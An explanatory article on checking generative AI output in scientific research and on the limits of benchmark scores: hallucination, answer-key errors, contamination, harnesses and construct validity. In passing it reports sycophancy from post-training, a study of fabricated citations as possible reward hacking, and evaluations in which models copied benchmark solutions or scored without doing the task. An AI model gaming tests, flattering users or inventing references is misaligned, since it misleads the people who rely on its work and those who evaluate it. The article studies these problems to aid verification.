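# Checking generative AI output in scientific work, and what benchmarks can and cannot show about it

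## Why AI output in research has to be checked

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text that plausibly follows. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built around such models. Researchers use them to find literature, draft papers, write analysis code, look for proofs and suggest hypotheses. Much of the output is right, but some of it is wrong and looks right, such as a correctly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist, or a summary of a paper that includes a result the paper doesn't contain. Plausible model output that is false or has no basis in any source is usually called hallucination.

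Verification means checking a specific output against something independent of the model that produced it, such as a library catalogue, the cited paper, the raw data or a new experiment. Asking the same model whether it is sure does not count, because both answers come from the same source.

### How a model produces text

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 1,000 English words are roughly 1,300 tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. LLMs generate essays, reference lists and computer programs by this same process.

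The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. In post-training, they adjust those numbers again, using human ratings and automatic scores, so that the model follows instructions and gives helpful answers. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, point out that post-training also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A researcher who pastes in an interpretation and asks for criticism may therefore get agreement instead.

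A language model on its own does not check its sentences against the world. When a user asks for a reference, it produces author names, a title, a year and a journal that fit the pattern of references on that topic, and it does this in the same way whether or not the article exists. Fluent output is evidence that the model has learned the patterns of scientific prose, but only weak evidence that a statement is true. This is easy to forget because fluency and accuracy go together to some extent in human authors. Someone who writes fluently about protein crystallography has probably spent years doing it, whereas an LLM can learn the style without that experience.

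Most assistants now add web search, document reading and code execution to the language model. These tools help because an assistant that finds a reference in a search result does not have to generate one itself. But as Sharpton and colleagues observe, a model can still misread the page it retrieved, and code can run without an error message and compute the wrong thing. Researchers therefore have to check that the retrieved source supports the model's claim and that the code computes what they intended.

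An early public example of these problems was Galactica, an LLM for science that Meta released as a demo in November 2022. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised that the model could summarize academic literature, solve maths problems and write scientific code. Users protested at output that sounded scientific but was false, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but she gave no figures. If she was right, training on scientific papers reduced hallucination but still did not make the output trustworthy. ChatGPT came out two weeks after the demo closed, with the same weakness, and reached far more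 people.

### Why guessing survives training

Developers could in principle train a model to output "I don't know" instead of guessing wherever its answer would be unreliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why they have not managed this. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The explanation starts with pretraining.

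Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random, and use the model to sort them. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. Let M be the share of statements that this procedure sorts wrongly, and G the share of falsehoods when the model generates text freely. Then

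G ≥ 2M − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. V/E is small wherever there are many more ways of being wrong than of being right (a birthday has 364 wrong dates), and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if the model's probabilities do not separate true from false in some area, the model will also generate falsehoods in that area, at about twice the sorting error or more.

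Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of a paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares learning such facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, where more photographs will not help. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues prove, in a stylized setting with error-free training data, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect at least roughly 20% of the birthdays the model generates to be wrong. Specialized science has many such facts, such as the sample size or page range of a little-cited study, which may appear once in the training text or not at all.

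The theorem covers only pretrained models. Hallucination can be avoided after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. They attribute hallucination in real assistants to the way developers grade them. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, typically one point for matching the answer key (the answers that the benchmark counts as correct) and nothing otherwise. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore the better policy however small p is, and developers who select models by score will select the ones that guess.

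Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same incentive to guess in four dominant benchmarks. It also finds that even a random guess beats abstaining on multiple-choice questions, while guessing on open-ended questions raises the score only if the model does better than random guessing.

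Figures from OpenAI show that the ranking of two models can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

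The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average gain from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested stated penalties of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. At penalties equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four still scored below zero, so a program that always outputs "I don't know" would have beaten them. These were 2025 models at default settings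 answering trivia, and the numbers will not carry over to research questions. But a user who types "only answer if you are sure" should expect the model to guess less often, not to stop guessing altogether.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account and attribute false answers to the transformer, the network design behind current models. They argue that it captures associations among tokens but has no representation of the world, so it cannot detect when a sentence is false, and no reward can change that. Their evidence is the Licensing Oracle, a module they built outside the model that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks unsupported ones. They report that it prevented every false answer. This is good evidence that outside checking works where such a store already exists, but much weaker evidence that training cannot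 help, and other results suggest that it can. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate responses 38.80% of the time, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30.00% of questions, against 58.67% for Gemma. GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 55.93% of the questions, which avoids false answers but leaves it not very useful.

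It is not yet known whether rewards in training cause models to invent references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to versions of open-weights models (models whose files anyone can download) from different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the post-trained versions but, with one exception, not in the purely pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. These results are consistent with training that rewarded answers that look well supported, but models that were simply following the instruction to cite would produce them too. Naboulsi had also registered a more specific prediction in advance, that invention would rise most where it was most tempting, and it failed. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and the study relies on one person's labels. *Hallucination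 Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, also treats the reward explanation as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random.

Someone using model output does not need to settle this dispute. Both sides agree that current models make confident errors, and neither has a way to identify them in the output.

### Why research is exposed

A false statement in a research paper can spread when later authors cite it, enter its numbers in a meta-analysis or design an experiment based on it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, say the scientific literature tends to perpetuate errors because it builds on itself in this way. Readers seldom repeat a study, since doing so can take as many resources as the original, and they trust that the authors and referees have checked it. That trust is unreliable for invented references.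 When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Some errors are also visible only to specialists. Any literate person can discover that an article does not exist, but it takes training in statistics to see that a model has recommended a test that ignores the nesting of cells within animals, because the recommendation will be coherent, well written and correct about everything else. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that itself builds AI tools for chemists, says the main thing domain experts add to automated checks is the ability to recognize an answer that is coherent but subtly wrong. Sharpton and colleagues point out that life scientists who want help with code or statistics because they lack training in them will find that help hard to check for the same reason.

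Less experienced researchers may be more likely to miss invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references on the preprint server arXiv had senior authors who had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than their counterparts on comparable papers. Newcomers know less of the literature and so have more trouble spotting an invented title, although the difference may also arise because they use AI tools more. Experienced researchers can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny they would give their own work.

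### Three questions about reliability

Someone who asks whether a model is reliable may want to know how often it is right on a test, how often it is right on their kind of work, or whether the output in front of them is right. Each question needs different evidence, and it is easy to offer one kind in place of another.

A benchmark score is evidence of how a model performs on a particular test, and even that evidence has limits. The answer key may contain errors. The model's training data may have included test questions or answers, which is called contamination, so that a high score partly reflects memorization. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits. A researcher who uses the same model in a plain chat window is therefore using a different system from the one tested.

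How well a benchmark score predicts a model's performance on one's own work depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Multiple-choice chemistry questions may mostly measure recall of textbooks, which is of limited use to a chemist who needs a route to a compound nobody has made. CAS warns of models that score well on internal benchmarks but fail under real experimental conditions. Testing the model on a sample of one's own tasks with known answers gives much more direct evidence.

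Even an exact error rate for one's own field does not show whether a particular output is correct. Suppose that a model gets 95% of references right in some specialty, and that the errors are independent. A list of 40 references will then contain two bad ones on average, and the chance that all 40 are good is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13%. Somebody has to check the whole list to find the bad ones.

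### What there is to check against

Nobody can check everything with equal rigour, and Sharpton and colleagues suggest matching the effort to how verifiable the output is, how much the researcher knows about the subject, and how serious an error would be. Verifiability varies widely. A catalogue search will usually expose a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a work that does not exist. Somebody has to read the cited work to detect a wrong-paper citation, which is a reference to a real work that does not support the claim attached to it. Proofs are unusual because software can check them completely, using a proof assistant such as Lean to check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Claims of discovery are at the other extreme because, as CAS remarks, a hypothesis would not be novel if the answer were already known.

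Software can do some of the checking. An LLM judge, for example, is a language model used to grade or check a model's output. Recall and precision measure how good any checker is, human or machine. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. If a manuscript contains ten errors and a checker raises eight flags, six of which are real errors, it misses four errors. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

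The costs in the table are relative to one another, for a single item of each type.

| Output | What to check it against | Cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Library catalogues, registries of article identifiers, the publisher's own page | Low; software can do most of the matching | Anyone, with a person to look at whatever the software fails to match |
| Claim about a source | The full text of the cited work, at the passage that bears on the claim | Low to moderate; higher if the claim turns on the methods | A careful reader for plain facts, a specialist for interpretation |
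| Analysis or code | The raw data, a rerun, test cases with known answers, a second analysis done independently | Moderate to high; a rerun is often cheap, judging whether the method suits the question is not | A programmer for the code, a statistician or specialist for the choice of method |
| Proof | The rules of logic, line by line or through a proof assistant | High; translation into a formal language takes skilled work, after which the machine check is cheap | A specialist in the area; with a proof assistant, software for the steps and a specialist to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem |
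| Claim of discovery | The earlier literature, to see whether it is new; fresh data or an experiment, to see whether it is true | Highest; it may need a laboratory and months of work | Specialists, preferably a group with no part in the original claim |

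## What a benchmark score says about the output in front of you

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A chemist who puts a question to Astra could take this score as the chance that the answer is right only if the test had enough questions, a correct answer key and no contamination, and if the chemist's harness and question were like those in the test. Some of these conditions fail by a point or two, and others by much more.

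GPQA Diamond's developers chose its questions with unusual care. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how they began with 448 questions written by experts and kept the 198 that two independent experts had answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had got wrong. On the full set, non-experts with web access averaged 34% after more than half an hour per question, compared with 25% for blind guessing. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when the benchmark came out.

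### Sampling error

Treat the 198 questions as a random sample from all the questions of this kind that experts could write. If a model would get a share p of them right in the long run, its score on n questions varies around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 96% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/198) = 0.0139, or 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.7 points, either side of the score, so Astra's long-run rate on such questions is probably between 93.3% and 98.7%. The formula is rough because Astra got only about eight questions wrong. Wilson's method, which works better for scores near 100%, gives 92.3% to 98.0%.

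The announcement also lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%, and Claude Fable 5 at 92.6%. The gap between the first two models is one or two questions. Even the 3.4-point gap between Astra and Fable 5 could easily be luck, since it is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, because models tend to miss the same questions and some of the noise cancels. That requires each model's result on each question, which developers' tables usually leave out. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes such results for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, although its grid of 19 models and 1,792 questions is only 39% filled.

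Scores also vary by chance because the model picks tokens partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Asking each question many times helps little if the answers to a question are usually all right or all wrong. Suppose a developer asks each of the 198 questions ten times and puts n = 1,980 into the formula, which gives a standard error of 0.44 points. In that case there are still only 198 independent pieces of evidence, and the true standard error stays near 1.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to analyse such data, and *evalci* cites it for corrected standard errors more than three times the usual ones.

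None of this suggests that developers make up their GPQA scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the test itself and got 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the developer's 86.4%, and 51.3% for Mistral Large, compared with the developer's 48.6%. Both differences are within one standard error. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives independent scores for Astra of 96.3% and 96.1% at two settings of reasoning effort.

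### Wrong answers in the answer key

The standard error accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for mistakes in the answer key, which can introduce much more error on hard benchmarks.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that can take a research mathematician hours or days. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed them, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. In a later analysis Epoch assumed an error rate of 10%, which it called conservative. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate found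 in the second reviews was about an eighth of the eventual rate, even though right and wrong are unusually clear in mathematics.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects, has a similar problem. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research. FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and with independent specialists. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The exam's developers later did their own check and found a lower figure, 18%.

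Ríos traces the errors to the developers' choice to keep only the questions that current models failed. This filter raises the error rate. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. If models get 80% of the 950 sound questions right, the filter keeps the other 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The error rate therefore rises from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240). It rises further as models improve, because the filter then removes more of the sound questions.

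Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, often because it lacked the expertise to judge them. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. The whole team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Model answers also formed part of the evidence for the repairs, so the new key may lean slightly towards the answers models tend to give.

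Newer audits also found problems with how benchmarks score answers. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave twelve models 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The effect was far larger in physics. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, a Yale-led team regraded six physics benchmarks, and physicists examined 250 answers that had been marked wrong. Only 12 contained a real physics error by the model.

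One model in that study went from around 32% on the CritPt benchmark to 94.4%, but the figures are not comparable because the second covers only the 54 problems the team retained and counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. A researcher with four answers and no answer key still has to work out which is right.

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key, and these tests are sometimes faulty too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that a model had often failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, were also broken.

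Most of these errors in the answer key lower scores, because a model that gives the right answer loses the point. They are therefore no reason to think that models are worse than their scores, but they do mean that a score of 60% doesn't imply a 40% error rate. They also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores 99% must have matched some of the wrong answers.

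### Contamination

A model can match a wrong answer in a benchmark's answer key because that answer was in its training data. This is especially likely for benchmarks built from public material, because developers train models on much of the public web.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source software. OpenAI began to suspect that models had trained on these tasks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about the parameter from later versions of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, over 15 turns per task, for details they should not have had. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the human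 programmer's fix, down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a third fix from a short hint. OpenAI concluded that all the frontier models it tested had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

Measuring how many points contamination adds is harder. One approach is to write new questions of the same kind. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, because it was concerned that models had already been trained on the older vulnerabilities. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer set may be harder. Either way, the 100% is a poor guide to how Astra would perform on new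 software.

Keeping questions private helps prevent leaks. Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. A more radical solution is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026, so they had no known solutions to leak. The problems are stated formally in Lean, which lets software check a proof.

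A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Models differ widely in how often they exploit such gaps, so two models with the same benchmark score may have reached it in different ways. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* gives results from a December 2026 evaluation by the testing company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios where a model could get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, did so 0.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time.

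In research, contamination matters most when the work is new. A model that has memorized a published dataset and its analysis can appear very capable when tested on them, but that memory won't help it analyze data collected last week.

### The harness

The clearest recent case of a harness effect is also from Astra's launch. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed.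 The scores, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% in the first harness and 99.9% in the second, and the higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Astra with no reasoning effort in the second harness scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the first. On this benchmark, the choice of harness changed scores more than the effort setting did, and by much more than the usual gap between leading models.

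Before launching Astra, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations had tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's launch table nevertheless put its 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched pair.

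Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models on equal terms and the second to see what a model can do with its provider's own tools. But the product a researcher uses may resemble neither. OpenAI notes that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its programming interface, where results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. It also says that each published score is the maximum over all effort settings, so someone who uses the default setting should expect that score at best.

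### Whether the test measures the work

Even a clean score in the right harness measures performance only on the benchmark's own tasks, which differ from the researcher's. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how well benchmarks represent work beyond their own tasks. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper: what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks stood in for that ability, how the scoring worked and what the authors concluded.

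Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "reasoning" and "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% included at least some questions chosen because the data were easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability.

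Most papers in the review had a single main reviewer, and when two people independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The exact percentages could shift with different reviewers, but the general finding would probably hold because many of the gaps, such as a missing error bar, are easy to see. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through these conferences, including some of the best known.

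Two examples from the review show how a model can do well on a test and still lack a related ability. AIME is a school mathematics contest that students sit without calculators, so its numbers keep the arithmetic easy. A score on it would not predict how well a model handles the large, awkward numbers common in real measurements. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful when people cite it as evidence of "logical reasoning", and they note that models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

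GPQA Diamond has the same problem for a working scientist. Its questions fit in a paragraph, have four options and contain everything needed for an answer, which research questions seldom do. According to the Astra announcement, the same model that scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, 60.3% on LifeSciBench, 49.3% on an internal test called MedChemBench, 37.1% on GeneBench Pro and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. These tests have different scoring rules and may have faulty answer keys of their own, so their scores don't give error rates for research either. But if we knew only these numbers and had to guess how often Astra would complete a data analysis correctly, 40.9% would be a much better starting point than 96.0%.

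### From an average to a single answer

Suppose the model's accuracy on work like the chemist's really is 96%. That figure is still an average over questions of very different difficulty. If one question in ten is unusual, a model that gets 99.5% of routine questions and 64.5% of unusual ones right will average 96%. If the chemist uses the model only when stuck, most of the questions will be unusual, and the error rate will be closer to 35% than to 4%.

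The average doesn't show which answers are wrong or distinguish small errors from serious ones. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching. Under that method, an answer that gets a melting point wrong by one degree loses one point, the same as an answer that gives a drug dose ten times too high.

Averages also hide inconsistency. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models get easy everyday questions right every time. The best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 tested got through all the repetitions and variants without an error, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). A model from one of Google's competitors had the top score for being right every time, 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability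 test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Being right every time is a harder standard than ordinary accuracy, and a useful one for anyone who plans to run the same prompt over thousands of records.

Assistants also give varying answers to the same question outside laboratories. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to five popular assistants every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right. But several assistants, asked when England had last won a major football trophy, correctly answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. A colleague who repeats a query and gets a different answer may not have done anything wrong.

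Small error rates also build up over a long task. An assistant that carries out a meta-analysis has to find the papers, extract the numbers, convert the units, choose a model, write the code and interpret the result, and each of these may take several steps. If each step has a 96% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps in an analysis are right is 0.96 to the 20th power, or 44%, so more than half of such analyses will contain at least one error. For 90% of analyses to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

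Real errors are not independent and tend to cluster in difficult tasks. When they do, more than 44% of the chains will have no errors, and the rest will have several each. A system that runs its code and checks the output can also fix some of its mistakes. The 44% is therefore an illustration, and 96% on GPQA is not a per-step success rate. The calculation does show why a model can seem nearly perfect in short exchanges and still fail often at long ones.

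### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still the cheapest way to rule out a weak tool, and they can do it in an afternoon. A model that scores 39% on GPQA Diamond, as GPT-4 did, is worse at science questions than one that scores 96%. The 57-point gap is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error or errors in the answer key. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, running the 198 questions at 10,000 tokens per answer would cost about $100. Agent benchmarks cost much more, as the ARC-AGI-3 bills show.

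Running a fixed test in a fixed harness is also a good way to detect regressions, which are losses of performance after an update. Providers revise their models often, and a laboratory that depends on one can rerun the same questions after each change. On a 198-question test with a starting score of 96%, a fall to 90% would be about 2.4 standard errors and worth investigating, but a fall to 94% would be indistinguishable from noise. A fixed test can also track progress over years, until scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI now considers GPQA clearly saturated, meaning it has little room left to separate the best models.

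There is a decent argument for relying on scores more heavily. Errors in a benchmark's answer key mostly lower scores, and they affect every model that takes the test. The revision of Humanity's Last Exam raised eight models' scores by similar amounts, so it probably didn't change much of their ranking. When physicists rechecked the models' supposed errors, they overwhelmingly sided with the models. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every capability test in the announcement that has a score for both, from mathematics to computer use, and it would be odd if all of those tests were misleading in the same direction. The usual alternative to a benchmark is one person's impression after a dozen chats, which has no error bar.

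 This argument holds up well for the claim that models are improving and for large differences between them. It is weaker as a guide to which of several good models to use, because the order changes with the test. These are the scores in the OpenAI announcement for the five models that have a result on Terminal-Bench Science:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Terminal-Bench Science |
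|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | no score given | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

Sol is 0.9 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on GPQA and 30 points behind it on Terminal-Bench Science. Astra leads on two of the tests but comes last of four on Humanity's Last Exam, by a margin too wide for sampling error to explain, though faulty answer keys or different tools may have contributed. Indexes that combine many benchmarks also rank the models differently. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra first on its overall index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The Artificial Analysis index in OpenAI's own table puts Fable 5.1 ahead, at 65.7 to 61.2.

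A benchmark score is weakest as evidence of the quality of finished work. The best check is to have experts judge the work itself, but only 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a more realistic setting. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five experienced engineers examined each task that an automatic filter had flagged and judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken. The most common fault, in 9.4% of all tasks, was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must have counted as passes at the higher rate.

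The physicists' regrading is stronger evidence for the models, but it covered only text problems with checkable answers. John Sous of Yale, who worked on the regrading, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He told The News International that it was "not clear yet" whether AI could do research from start to finish, because interesting physics often begins with something confusing that nobody has yet turned into a problem. Benchmarks start after that stage because they need a question and an answer to score.

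## Testing a model on work from your own field

An AI assistant's results depend much more on the task than on which leading model does it. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's leading models on questions from 43 kinds of research work. GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1 on retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones) and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. The six best models averaged between 0.600 and 0.658 across all 43 kinds of work, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. A chemist with a spectrum to interpret would learn very little from those averages, and even less from a general science score.

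### The Scientific Discovery Evaluation

Song and colleagues call their test the Scientific Discovery Evaluation. Panels of specialists in four sciences started from research projects that interested them and divided each project into scenarios, which are reusable pieces of work such as predicting the product of a reaction. They collected 1,125 questions under 43 scenarios, writing some by hand and generating others from open datasets, and kept a question only if the panel agreed that it was valid and its answer correct. These were the best scores in each science:

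| Science | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Materials science | 486 | 0.75 | GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, 11 points above its score in materials science and 26 above its score in physics. This gap alone is weak evidence that general scores transfer poorly, because the new questions may be harder and some scenarios have their own scoring rules (a proposed molecular structure earns partial credit for resembling the right one). The spread between scenarios is better evidence, because no single general score could predict both a 0.85 on one scenario and a 0.23 on another. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better, but there is no reason to expect them to improve equally on every task.

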